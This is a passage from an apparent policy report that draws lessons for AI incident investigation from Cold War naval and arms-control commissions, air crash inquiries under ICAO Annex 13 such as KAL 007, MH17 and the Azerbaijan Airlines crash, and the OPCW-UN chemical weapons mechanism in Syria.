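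When a captain reports a violation, the captain's navy complains to the other navy through the naval attaché at the embassy. Once a year, delegations led by admirals meet, alternately in each country, to review the year's incidents. They publish no findings and take no votes. The American navy stamped papers for these meetings as being for American and Soviet eyes only, according to Winkler, a historian of the agreement writing for the U.S. Naval Institute. A diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s saw a Soviet admiral admit that a pilot had broken the agreement and promise to punish him. The diplomat thought such an admission was unheard of in arms control talks.

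Each navy prepares its own account for the review and brings its own photographs, and neither has to let the other question its crews, so the review is still not a joint investigation. But people who know how ships handle at least see both accounts together.

### Did it reduce incidents?

Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement, citing an article by the retired admiral Eric McVadon. But Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, note that incidents had already dropped sharply from late 1968 through 1969, before any agreement, partly because the United States had complained about them. Incidents rose again in 1970, when more than 200 Soviet vessels took part in a worldwide exercise, so some later fall was likely even without the agreement.

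The improvement after 1972 lasted much longer than the earlier lull, though, even as the Soviet navy kept expanding. In 1985 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far below the level of the 1960s and early 1970s. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) quotes his account of how the reviews worked, which is better evidence than the totals. Lehman said that when a new type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting and it stopped. When the Soviets objected to the way American fighters approached their bombers, the Americans changed their procedures.

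### How the naval talks survived

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 nearly stopped the two navies from meeting the following May. In April 1980 the Americans counted eight Soviet violations against one American ship, the Harlan County, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the American navy considered postponing the May review. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the place to seek redress for such violations. The delegation went to Moscow as planned but skipped the lavish excursions. According to Winkler, the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

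After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin in September 1983, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's channel. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports the American fleet commander's account that the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out" and they did. At the next review, the Soviet delegation was unusually conciliatory.

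The navies missed one date for their annual review, in May 1985. That March a Soviet sentry in East Germany had killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, and the Soviet government neither apologised nor paid compensation. According to Winkler's article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, postponed the review to November. United Press International reported at the time that the Soviets cancelled after the Pentagon cut the social events (*Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*, Los Angeles Times). In both accounts the killing led to the delay, and both governments may have acted to bring it about. The State Department said both sides still considered the talks important and would look for another date.

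The reviews could also help settle a dispute that the navies had no authority to resolve. In 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage, and two Soviet ships deliberately bumped them. Griffiths writes that admirals discussed the incident frankly at the review four months later and made recommendations to their governments, which agreed on a common reading of the law the following year. Nobody needed to establish who had hit whom, because the Soviets acknowledged acting under orders.

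Redden and Saunders think these talks lasted when so many others lapsed mainly because of fear of escalation. By 1970 the two fleets met all over the world with nuclear weapons aboard, and Soviet admirals worried about their own inexperienced captains. Both navies also ran surveillance missions by then, so each had ships that the other could harass. The Air University review of Winkler's book makes the related point that the navies cooperated partly because of the political tension. Prestige also gave the Soviet navy a reason to keep the talks going. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, told Winkler that the Soviet navy valued the agreement because it set the service apart from the rest of the Soviet forces.

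The agreement outlived the Soviet Union, though Moss mentions gaps of several years between reviews. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that the United States used the June 2016 review in Naples to object to Russian aircraft flying low over American ships earlier that year. The two navies met again in 2017.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The day after the naval agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and an interim agreement limiting offensive missiles. They created the Standing Consultative Commission to handle questions about compliance. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, with one commissioner and a deputy from each side, and could act only by agreement. The parties supplied information voluntarily, as under the 1904 declaration on the Dogger Bank. The proceedings stayed confidential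 unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

The commission had evidence beyond what the accused party chose to provide. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that under some treaties the two countries relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to track each other's weapons. The 1972 agreements worked this way and barred both sides from interfering with the satellites. An American commissioner in Geneva could therefore ask about something unusual already detected in a Soviet missile field. An outside investigator of an AI incident usually has no comparable source of independent evidence.

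In its first years the commission resolved several suspected violations. American satellites had spotted new silos that looked like illegal launchers at Soviet missile bases. The Soviets explained that they were underground command posts, and the Americans eventually accepted this after watching them longer. In 1975 the United States complained that the Soviets were using an air-defence radar to track missiles in flight, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviets complained about shelters that covered American silos during construction, and the Americans made the shelters smaller. In 1976 the Soviets admitted that they were late in dismantling 41 old launchers and promised to finish within months.

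All of these were ambiguous or easy to correct, and confidentiality let the accused side explain itself or quietly change its behaviour. The public learned the details mainly because the Carter administration released an account in 1978, when it wanted the Senate to trust the next treaty.

In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help to guide a missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was far inland and faced across Siberia. The Soviets told the commission that it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted. The Americans thought its position and design made no sense for that purpose.

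Neither side could outvote the other, and there was no neutral member to request an inspection of the building. In January 1984, President Reagan told Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation. After that, the Soviets could no longer have corrected it quietly. They responded with charges about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1987 they let American congressmen visit the unfinished site, and in October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly conceded that it broke the treaty. By then the Soviet leadership had changed its policy towards the United States.

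Critics could fairly say that the commission had spent years discussing something plainly visible from space. Its defenders could answer that the Reagan administration was less interested in a private settlement than in proving that the Soviets cheated. Both seem right, but the bigger problem was that the Soviet government had lied about an expensive project and would have had to tear it down to comply, which a body that decides by consensus cannot force a member to do.

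### New START and the notices that continued

Later arms treaties kept the same kind of commission but gave it much better evidence. START I, signed in 1991, allowed inspectors on both sides' bases. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the treaty's commission also met confidentially and decided by consensus, and that diplomats and the commission resolved the disputes. New START, which took effect in 2011, set up a successor, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, and provided for inspections, regular data exchanges and notices sent through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices over the treaty's life.

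Russia stopped taking part in this arrangement in stages. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia barred them from resuming. The commission last met in October 2021, and Russia called off a session due to open in Cairo in November 2022. The United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023. In February, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension, so Russia stopped the inspections and data sharing without giving notice of withdrawal.

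The United States responded by withholding its own data and notices under the treaty. It also revoked the visas of Russian inspectors in June 2023, according to Wasil and colleagues. Both governments said they would respect the limits on warheads and launchers, but neither could now check the other's compliance on site. New START's commission was still not meeting when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

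Despite the suspension of New START, both countries said they would keep warning each other of ballistic missile launches. A separate 1988 agreement requires those warnings, and neither side wanted the other to mistake a test for an attack. An agreement on AI incidents could likewise put warnings, or the duty to preserve logs, in a separate text that stays in force if the investigation arrangement collapses.

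### The US–China military lines

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a maritime consultation agreement. Like the 1972 naval agreement, it provides for confidential yearly meetings, but it contains no rules of conduct or signals. According to the text on the Federation of American Scientists' site, the parties set the agenda by consensus and hold special meetings only if both agree. A party that cannot take part only has to say so in writing, and either can leave on three months' notice.

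Three years later, on 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for eleven days. The pilots' only communication had been hand signals from the Chinese side, which the Americans didn't understand. Griffiths notes that neither headquarters could get a message to the other quickly enough to make a difference. China had the aircraft, which it wanted to examine, and the United States had its crew's account once they were home.

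Pedrozo, who had worked on the agreement as an adviser, lists a special meeting in Guam that September about the collision and another session in Beijing in December. Griffiths therefore slightly overstates the case in adding that the two sides had no forum afterwards where they could lay out the facts in private. But the Guam meeting came after five months of public accusations, and after Washington had given the carefully worded expression of regret that got the crew home.

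The two militaries agreed in 2008 to set up a telephone link between their defence ministries, and in 2014 and 2015 they added detailed rules for encounters at sea and in the air. China still withheld contact in protest. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and the maritime consultation meetings. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

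The US and Chinese presidents agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, though *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* (UA.News) describes use of the channel as limited. Contact was more regular in 2026, when officers met under the 1998 agreement in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November. *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (Anadolu, 2026) reports that in Hawaii the Chinese side again objected to close-in reconnaissance, the activity behind the 2001 collision.

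A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. UA.News and the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias, in *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*, called it the group's first meeting. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), called it the fourth. The Global Times count must be closer, because the South China Morning Post, in *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention*, had reported on a meeting of the same group in October 2020. The 2020 meeting endorsed "post-crisis assessment", the closest the two militaries have come to planning to examine an incident together. At the 2026 meeting they discussed additional channels and faster ways to exchange information. The governments had agreed in September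 to speed up work on a memorandum about crisis communication, but had not yet announced a finished text.

### Why some lines were answered

The channels that worked were used routinely. Operators tested the Moscow–Washington hotline every hour, and the US and Soviet navies expected to meet every year whether or not there had been an incident. A call on the Chinese hotline usually meant trouble, and someone had to decide in the middle of it whether to answer.

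The person at the other end also needed permission to talk. Soviet admirals had it under an agreement their government signed at a summit. In a U.S. Naval Institute article, Winkler contrasts this with the Chinese agreements, which were signed only by the defence ministry and which the central leadership has repeatedly told the ministry to set aside. Each side now also releases video of the other's dangerous flying, and Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would ever admit to bad piloting after such publicity.

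A hotline works only while both sides want it to. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) proposes crisis hotlines and incident sharing for AI, but acknowledges that states can easily discard such voluntary measures. No design has made an unwilling government answer, and the balloon call is a clear example. Comparing the Soviet and Chinese cases also can't establish that design made the difference, because the Soviet Union already had stronger reasons to fear an accident.

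Even so, governments are usually divided over whether to talk. In 1980 senior American officers were inclined to postpone the naval review, but the fixed date and the fear of seeming to break the agreement helped the lawyer who argued for attending. Had the rules required both sides to agree to each meeting, as the 1998 text does for special meetings, the reluctant officers could have blocked the review by doing nothing. Good design can probably keep a channel open during a quarrel that neither government means to push very far.

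Naval talks can do much less when one side benefits from the danger. Redden and Saunders argue that the rules for American and Chinese ships were already adequate in 2012, and that China sometimes ignored them to make American surveillance near its coast too risky to continue. They expected China's calculation might change over 10 to 15 years, as its navy operated further from home and became vulnerable to the same treatment. The busier calendar of talks in 2026 falls within that period, although the two presidents' three meetings that year may explain it just as well.

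## Air crash investigations when a state withholds evidence, 1983 to 2025

The Cold War navies and arms commissions discussed their incidents in private, but under civil aviation rules an inquiry into a crash ends with a published report. One state leads the inquiry and other states take part. These rules were designed mainly for mechanical failures and pilot error, but governments have also had to apply them after soldiers shot down airliners, when the state responsible held some of the evidence.

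### How an Annex 13 inquiry works

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel. In certain circumstances, Article 26 obliges a state to hold an inquiry when a foreign aircraft crashes in its territory. The convention's Annex 13, which ICAO's governing Council first adopted in 1951, sets out the procedure, according to ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010).

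Under the current text, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the state where the crash happened leads the investigation. That state must protect the wreckage and quickly notify up to four others: the state of registry, the airline's home state, and the states of design and manufacture. It names an investigator-in-charge, and its investigation authority must be independent of its aviation regulators. If an aircraft crashes on the high seas, the state of registry opens the inquiry.

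Each notified state may send an accredited representative, with advisers who can come from the airline or the manufacturer. The representatives may visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, attend the reading of the flight recorders and join the discussion of causes. In return, they must give the inquiry all the relevant information they have and keep its progress confidential. A state that supplies information, facilities or experts on request may also send a representative, though the lead state can limit that representative's role to the matter the state helped with. A state whose citizens died may send an expert with narrower rights.

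The lead state can delegate all or part of the inquiry to another state or a regional body, if both agree. *Update on AIG Area* (Chakib, 2022), a presentation by an ICAO officer, describes a newer rule for when the lead state neither investigates nor delegates, which has applied since November 2020. The state of registry can ask in writing to take over, followed in order by the airline's home state and the states of design and manufacture. If the lead state doesn't reply within 30 days, the state that asked should investigate with the information available. The rule therefore treats a government's silence as consent. But it is only a recommendation, the lead state can block it by refusing outright, and it gives the requesting state no right to enter the site or see the wreckage.

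The formal deadlines are short. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation, lists a deadline of 30 days for a preliminary report on an accident that draws heightened public attention, and 12 months, if possible, for the final report. If the final report is late, the lead state must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the crash. Before publishing the final report, the lead state sends a draft to the participating states, which usually have 30 days to comment and can ask for 60. The lead state must either incorporate their comments or, if they wish, append them.

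The lead state decides the findings, whereas the Dogger Bank admirals voted on theirs. The other states can't block the report, but they can have their technical disagreements published in the same volume, so a hostile participant can't complain that its side was left out.

The inquiry's only purpose is to prevent accidents. Annex 13 keeps it separate from any proceedings over blame or liability and restricts other uses of cockpit recordings and witness statements, because people may stop talking to investigators if they expect their statements to be used in court. In principle, this separation also lets a government help establish what happened without admitting guilt. This works better when the cause is a cracked engine part than when it is a missile, because explaining a missile strike comes close to saying who was responsible.

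### Korean Air Lines flight 007

On 31 August 1983 (1 September local time), a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people aboard. The airliner was flying from Anchorage to Seoul and was 360 miles off course, according to *Closing the File on Flight 007* (Sayle, 1993). The Soviet government said it had proof that the aircraft was spying for the United States.

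That September, ICAO's Council ordered the organization's staff to conduct a fact-finding investigation. The investigators had American and Japanese air traffic recordings, but no flight recorders and no recordings of the Soviet pilots and their commanders. They simulated routes the aircraft might have flown. In December they reported two main possibilities: that the autopilot had held a constant compass heading, or that the crew had entered a wrong starting position in the navigation computers. They found no evidence that the crew knew of the error, but could not determine its cause.

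The flight recorders could have settled this, but Soviet divers had secretly recovered them within two months of the crash, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The defence minister and the head of the KGB advised keeping the recorders from ICAO, because Western governments could use the data as easily as Moscow could. The first inquiry therefore had to work without them, and it honestly presented its explanations as hypotheses.

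The concealment lasted until after the Soviet Union collapsed. In October 1992 President Yeltsin gave Soviet files to South Korean officials and the victims' families, and said he regretted "that our country did not tell the truth about what happened", The Moscow Times reported. The files confirmed most of the American, Japanese and South Korean account, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release*. On 18 December ICAO's Council decided to complete the 1983 investigation, according to ICAO's *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation* (1993). Russia handed over the tapes in January 1993.

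ICAO had the recorders read in Paris, at the laboratory of the French accident investigation bureau, where officials from Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States met its team. Russia also supplied recordings of its fighter pilots and command centres, and the United States and Japan supplied their air traffic tapes. The team checked both the physical tapes and their contents for signs of tampering (ICAO, 1993). Having tapes from several countries helped, because a radio call from the airliner to Tokyo should appear on both the cockpit tape that Moscow had kept and a Japanese tape, so forging only one would have left a mismatch.

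The team then visited all four countries. According to ICAO, it met three of the divers in Russia but not the pilot who had fired, so it had to rely on published articles for answers to its questions for him. In May 1993 it went through its findings with the four governments in Montreal. South Korea asked for a simulation of the flight, which ICAO says took place in Seoul in early June.

The reopened inquiry established that the aircraft had held a constant magnetic heading because the crew had either left the autopilot in heading mode or switched to the navigation computers too late for the computers to take over, and that the crew had not noticed. It also found that Soviet commanders had assumed the aircraft was an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane and had not tried everything they could to identify it. These findings refuted the spying claim much more firmly than the 1983 report could.

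They did not produce full agreement. A separate Russian report still treated the crew's mistake as the main cause and claimed that the fighter had attacked only after proper attempts at contact. *More Facts on Flight 007*, a commentary in the same American newspaper, The Christian Science Monitor, called that claim a gross misrepresentation. Few people were still following the case when the final report came out on 14 June 1993, and a commentator in the South China Morning Post complained that no major network had mentioned it.

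Moscow released the recorders because its political leadership changed, as with the Krasnoyarsk radar. Nothing in ICAO's procedures had forced the Soviet government to give them up. The procedures did contribute an open file, a body trusted to finish the work and states that had kept their own tapes for a decade. Annex 13 now requires a state to reopen a closed inquiry when significant new evidence appears, but this duty would have achieved little if Moscow had destroyed the recorders in 1983.

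### EgyptAir flight 990

A joint inquiry can also split when both sides have seen the evidence. On 31 October 1999 an EgyptAir Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo dived into the Atlantic off Massachusetts, killing all 217 people aboard. It crashed in international waters, so Egypt, as the state of registry, had the right to lead the inquiry. Egypt delegated the work to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which was close to the site and had the equipment to recover the wreckage. Egyptian investigators took part throughout.

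The recorders showed that the relief first officer was alone in the cockpit when the dive began. He repeated an Arabic phrase meaning "I rely on God", the autopilot disconnected, and the nose dropped. The captain came back and asked what was happening. Then the two elevators, the tail panels that raise and lower the nose, moved in opposite directions instead of together as they normally do, and someone shut off the engines.

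Within weeks the American board was preparing to hand the case to the FBI as a possible crime. Egypt objected, and the board kept the case. In its 2002 report, the board attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs and said it had not determined why he made them. The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority rejected this finding and argued that a fault in the right elevator's controls could have caused the dive. It pointed to sheared rivets among the recovered parts and argued that the recordings showed a crew trying to save the aircraft.

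The American explanation is stronger. The board tested possible elevator failures and found none that matched the recorded movements, and it concluded that a pilot could have recovered from the failures it tested. But each government had an interest in the outcome, since Egypt owned the airline and Boeing was an American company. Shared access narrowed the dispute to what had moved the elevators, since both sides accepted that they had moved and that the aircraft had dived. Unlike the Korean joint observer team of 1967, the American board had to reach a conclusion and defend it in detail, so outsiders can judge how strong each side's case is.

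### Malaysia Airlines flight 17

On 17 July 2014 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur broke up over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard, 196 of them Dutch citizens. Ukraine had the right to lead the inquiry, but it was fighting Russian-backed separatists in the area, and Russia was already blaming Ukraine for the crash. Within a week, Ukraine delegated the inquiry to the Dutch Safety Board.

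Separatists held the site where Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 crashed in July 2014. They gave the flight recorders to Malaysian officials, and a British laboratory read them. Fighting delayed recovery of the wreckage until November. The Dutch Safety Board still had other evidence, including fragments that doctors had removed from the bodies of the cockpit crew. In October 2015 it reported that the warhead of a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile, had exploded just outside the cockpit. It calculated that the missile had come from an area of about 320 square kilometres in eastern Ukraine. In keeping with Annex 13, the board did not say who had launched the missile.

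Russia had an accredited representative in the investigation because it had supplied information, and it used its right to comment. The missile's Russian manufacturer argued that the missile was an older type fired from a different place, and the Dutch board published the Russian objections with its reasons for rejecting them. Having a representative did not guarantee that a state would share everything. Russia had told the board that it had not kept its raw radar data, but in 2016 it presented some that it said it had found.

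A separate team of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine investigated who was criminally responsible for shooting down Flight MH17. Its evidence had to meet the standards of a criminal court. Malaysia proposed an international tribunal in July 2015. Eleven members of the UN Security Council voted for it and three abstained, but Russia vetoed it. The five countries agreed to use Dutch courts instead, so the criminal investigation continued. In 2018 the team announced that the missile launcher had come from a Russian army brigade based in Kursk.

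The Netherlands and Australia then held Russia legally responsible and opened talks with it in 2019. Russia left the talks in October 2020, three months after the Netherlands took it to the European Court of Human Rights. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian, in their absence, of murder and acquitted a third Russian. The investigators suspended their work in February 2023. They had strong indications that President Putin had approved supplying the missile system, but not enough evidence to prosecute anyone else, and they thought any further evidence was in Russia.

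In May 2025 ICAO's Council upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands that Russia had broken the rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. Members had unanimously recognised that duty in 1984, as ICAO recalled when closing the inquiry into flight 007. Russia had walked out of the Council proceedings in 2024, and it appealed to the International Court of Justice after losing. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for the downing of MH17 and for failing to investigate it properly. Russia had ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, but the court still had jurisdiction over earlier events, as Helfer's account of treaty exit would suggest.

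By 2025 Russia had vetoed a tribunal and withdrawn from the talks, the Council case and the convention. None of this prevented findings against it, but even after those findings Russia did not hand over the convicted men or say who had given the order to fire. Answering that last question probably depended most on Russian evidence.

### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people aboard, 38 died. The aircraft was damaged over Russia, but the pilots flew it across the Caspian Sea, so Kazakhstan led the inquiry. If it had crashed near Grozny, Russia would have controlled the wreckage and the investigation.

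Azerbaijan rejected an inquiry by the Interstate Aviation Committee, a Moscow-based body that investigates crashes in several former Soviet states, because it doubted the committee's impartiality. Kazakhstan sent the recorders to Brazil, where the Embraer was made, according to Online.ua's *Kazakhstan receives data from Azerbaijan Airlines black boxes from Brazil*. Brazil already had a place in the inquiry under Annex 13 and had little reason to favour either Russia or Azerbaijan. Turan's *Brazilian Company Cenipa Completes Analysis of Black Box from Embraer Plane Crash* reports that the recorders arrived on 1 January 2025 and that the Brazilian air force's investigators had extracted and checked the data by 4 January. Matvienko's *AZAL Plane Crash* notes that Azerbaijani and Russian representatives worked alongside them, which made the data hard for Russia to dispute.

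Kazakhstan's preliminary report followed in early February. It described foreign metal objects lodged in the aircraft, whereas the first Russian explanation had been a bird strike, according to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025). Trend's *Ramzan Kadyrov reiterates condolences over Baku–Grozny aircraft crash* lists the main findings. The aircraft was in working order when it left Baku, and it lost its GPS signal in Russian airspace. After the captain decided to turn back from Grozny, the cockpit recorder picked up two sounds from outside, 24 seconds apart. One hydraulic system failed four seconds after the first sound, and the other two soon followed. Investigators found holes in the tail, left wing and left engine, but no sign of a bird strike. About eight minutes after the main controls failed, a liaison officer told Grozny that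 "Carpet", the Russian procedure for closing airspace, was in force.

The preliminary report did not identify what had been fired or by whom, but it made the bird-strike explanation very hard to believe. In October 2025 President Putin told Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, that two Russian air-defence missiles had exploded close to the aircraft. The two governments' wish to repair their bad relations surely influenced that admission, so the inquiry does not fully explain it. But by then the original denial was contradicted by recorder data that Russia's representative had helped to examine.

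Kazakhstan published an interim report on 29 December 2025, and in March 2026 its deputy prime minister said the commission was consolidating the experts' conclusions. The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan, Russia, the manufacturer and international aviation organisations as taking part. In April Russia and Azerbaijan reached a settlement that included compensation. Kazakhstan said it would continue investigating regardless, according to Report's *Kazakhstan continues probe into AZAL crash near Aktau* (2026). A two-party commission would probably have closed once its members settled. By late November 2026, Kazakhstan had still not published a final report.

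### Why the system outlasts a hostile state

Evidence about an airliner crash is usually spread among many parties. The manufacturer has the drawings, the airline has the maintenance records, controllers in several countries have tapes and radar data, and the wreckage lies wherever it falls. Russia could withhold its radar data and access to its soldiers after flight 17, but the missile fragments were in the Netherlands with the bodies. Concealment worked best after flight 007, when the Soviet government secretly held both flight recorders, but investigators could still narrow the cause to two possibilities. An AI investigation board modelled on air-safety boards would start without the advantage of evidence spread this widely.

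The participating states also know their rights before anyone knows whom the findings will embarrass. They do not have to negotiate terms during a crisis, as Britain and Russia did in 1904. Kazakhstan, for example, sent the recorders to Brazil within a week. A state gets a place in the inquiry because of its role, such as having built the aircraft, so no government has to persuade its rival to accept a particular neutral party.

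Commerce gives states a reason to stay in the wider system. Airlines all over the world fly the same aircraft models, so a defect that one country hides can kill another country's passengers. A state that keeps foreign investigators out of one crash investigation may need access to one abroad after the next crash. A state that left the Chicago Convention would also risk losing the common rules that let its airlines fly over and land in other countries. These interests are probably a large part of why Russia remained a member of ICAO even though it abandoned several proceedings over flight 17.

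The commercial argument explains why states remain members better than it explains why they are honest in a given case. When a missile destroys a sound aircraft, the industry has no defect to fix, and in the EgyptAir 990 investigation commercial interests set the US and Egyptian governments against each other. It is also hard to say which of these conditions matters most, because aviation has had all of them together.

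### Slow findings and control by the state of the crash

Even cooperative inquiries often miss the 12-month target. The Dutch report on flight 17 took 15 months and the American report on EgyptAir 990 more than two years. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, found that only 48 percent of accidents since 2018 had a published final report, according to a background note in Centre for Aviation's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest*. The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that ICAO's requirement to publish is a binding standard. Many states evidently ignore it without much penalty.

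ICAO cannot search an office or summon a witness, so two days after the Azerbaijan Airlines crash it could do little more than call on its members to cooperate fully (*Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 accident investigation*, 2024). A state can also opt out of a standard by notifying ICAO that its own practice differs. An earlier amendment provided for investigators to have access to all "available" evidence, but Chakib warns in *Proposed Amendment to Annex 13* that officials could read "available" as permission to withhold sensitive material.

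When the state where an aircraft crashed is also a suspect, its control of the investigation is the most serious weakness. In January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran denied it for three days and then led the inquiry. The flight recorders were not read until six months later, in Paris, and Iran's 2021 report blamed a mistake by a missile crew. Canada and Ukraine, which had both lost citizens, said the report failed to explain why the mistake had been possible. Iran had followed much of the procedure, but its investigators answered to the same government as the Revolutionary Guards.

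ICAO has partly acknowledged the problem. In March 2026 its Council adopted changes to Annex 13 for cases with a conflict of interest, after inquiries that, according to ICAO, states had terminated or transferred, sometimes without any report. The changes remove the word "available" and state that a suspected attack does not end the duty to complete a safety investigation. New guidance also encourages a state with a conflict to delegate the inquiry or invite outside observers. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) supported the changes and gives aircraft downings as the kind of case they cover. It describes delegation as voluntary, so a government that has shot down an airliner over its own territory will still be free to investigate itself. The new provisions on conflicts of interest apply from 23 November 2028.

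## Investigations stopped by a veto or a walkout, 2015 to 2025

A state that leads an air crash inquiry can finish it even if other governments object. Inquiries created by the UN Security Council usually have a fixed term, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a renewal. In 2017 Russia used its veto to end an investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2024 it did the same to a panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea. Other states set up replacements for both without Russia's consent. But nobody could replace the Russian officers who walked out of a joint ceasefire centre in eastern Ukraine. After the Nord Stream pipelines exploded in 2022, even friendly governments failed to form a full joint inquiry.

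### The joint mechanism for Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. By early 2015 its fact-finding mission in Syria had concluded with high confidence that someone had used chlorine as a weapon in three villages, but it had no mandate to identify who was responsible. On 7 August 2015, nine days after Russia vetoed a tribunal for Malaysia Airlines flight 17, the UN Security Council voted unanimously to create a body with that mandate.

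The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015), Establishing Mechanism to Identify Perpetrators* (2015) reproduces the mandate of the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, which was to identify those responsible "to the greatest extent feasible" wherever the fact-finding mission had found a likely attack. Syria had to give the mechanism full access to any place, person or material the mechanism had reasonable grounds to examine. The mandate lasted one year, and only the Council could extend it.

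An independent panel of three led the mechanism, which had 23 staff in New York, The Hague and Damascus, according to the UN fact sheet *OPCW – UN Joint Investigative Mechanism* (2018). "Joint" referred to the OPCW and the UN. The warring parties could supply evidence but had no seats.

In 2016 the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism found Syrian government forces responsible for three chemical attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Islamic State group (ISIL) responsible for one at Marea. Russia still voted that November to renew the mandate for a second year, so the findings against its ally did not end the cooperation.

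The stakes rose in April 2017, when sarin, a nerve agent, killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun and the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in response. Syria was supposed to have given up all its sarin under a 2013 disarmament deal that Russia had helped broker, so a finding against Syria would also mean that it had cheated on that deal.

Russia vetoed the mechanism's renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before its report on Khan Shaykhun was due. Sanders-Zakre's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* recounts that Russia left open the possibility of changing its position after seeing the report. The mechanism then blamed Syria for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun and ISIL for a mustard gas attack at Umm Hawsh. On 16 November, Russia vetoed a one-year extension that eleven of the Council's fifteen members supported. Russia's own draft, which would have sent investigators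 to Khan Shaykhun and the airbase, won four votes. The following day, Russia vetoed a 30-day extension that twelve members supported, and the mechanism closed.

Russia complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and could not show a full chain of custody, the record of who has handled each piece of evidence. The investigators said they had not visited because the site was too dangerous and too much time had passed. These were still real weaknesses, and the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate* shows that China, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan also had misgivings about the methods or conclusions. But Russia vetoed even the 30-day extension, under which the Secretary-General would have proposed changes to the mechanism's structure and methods, so its main objection was probably to the result.

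Egypt's ambassador told the Council that improving the methods required separating the renewal of the mandate from discussion of the mechanism's reports. The two were only weeks apart, so a government could wait to see whom the investigators blamed before deciding whether to renew their mandate.

### The team that OPCW members created by vote

No state has a veto in the OPCW's conference of member states. When consensus fails, two-thirds of those voting, not counting abstentions, can decide a matter of substance. Britain and 30 other countries called for the OPCW itself to identify perpetrators, and on 27 June 2018 the conference agreed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. That was 77 percent of the votes cast, though fewer than half of the organization's 193 members.

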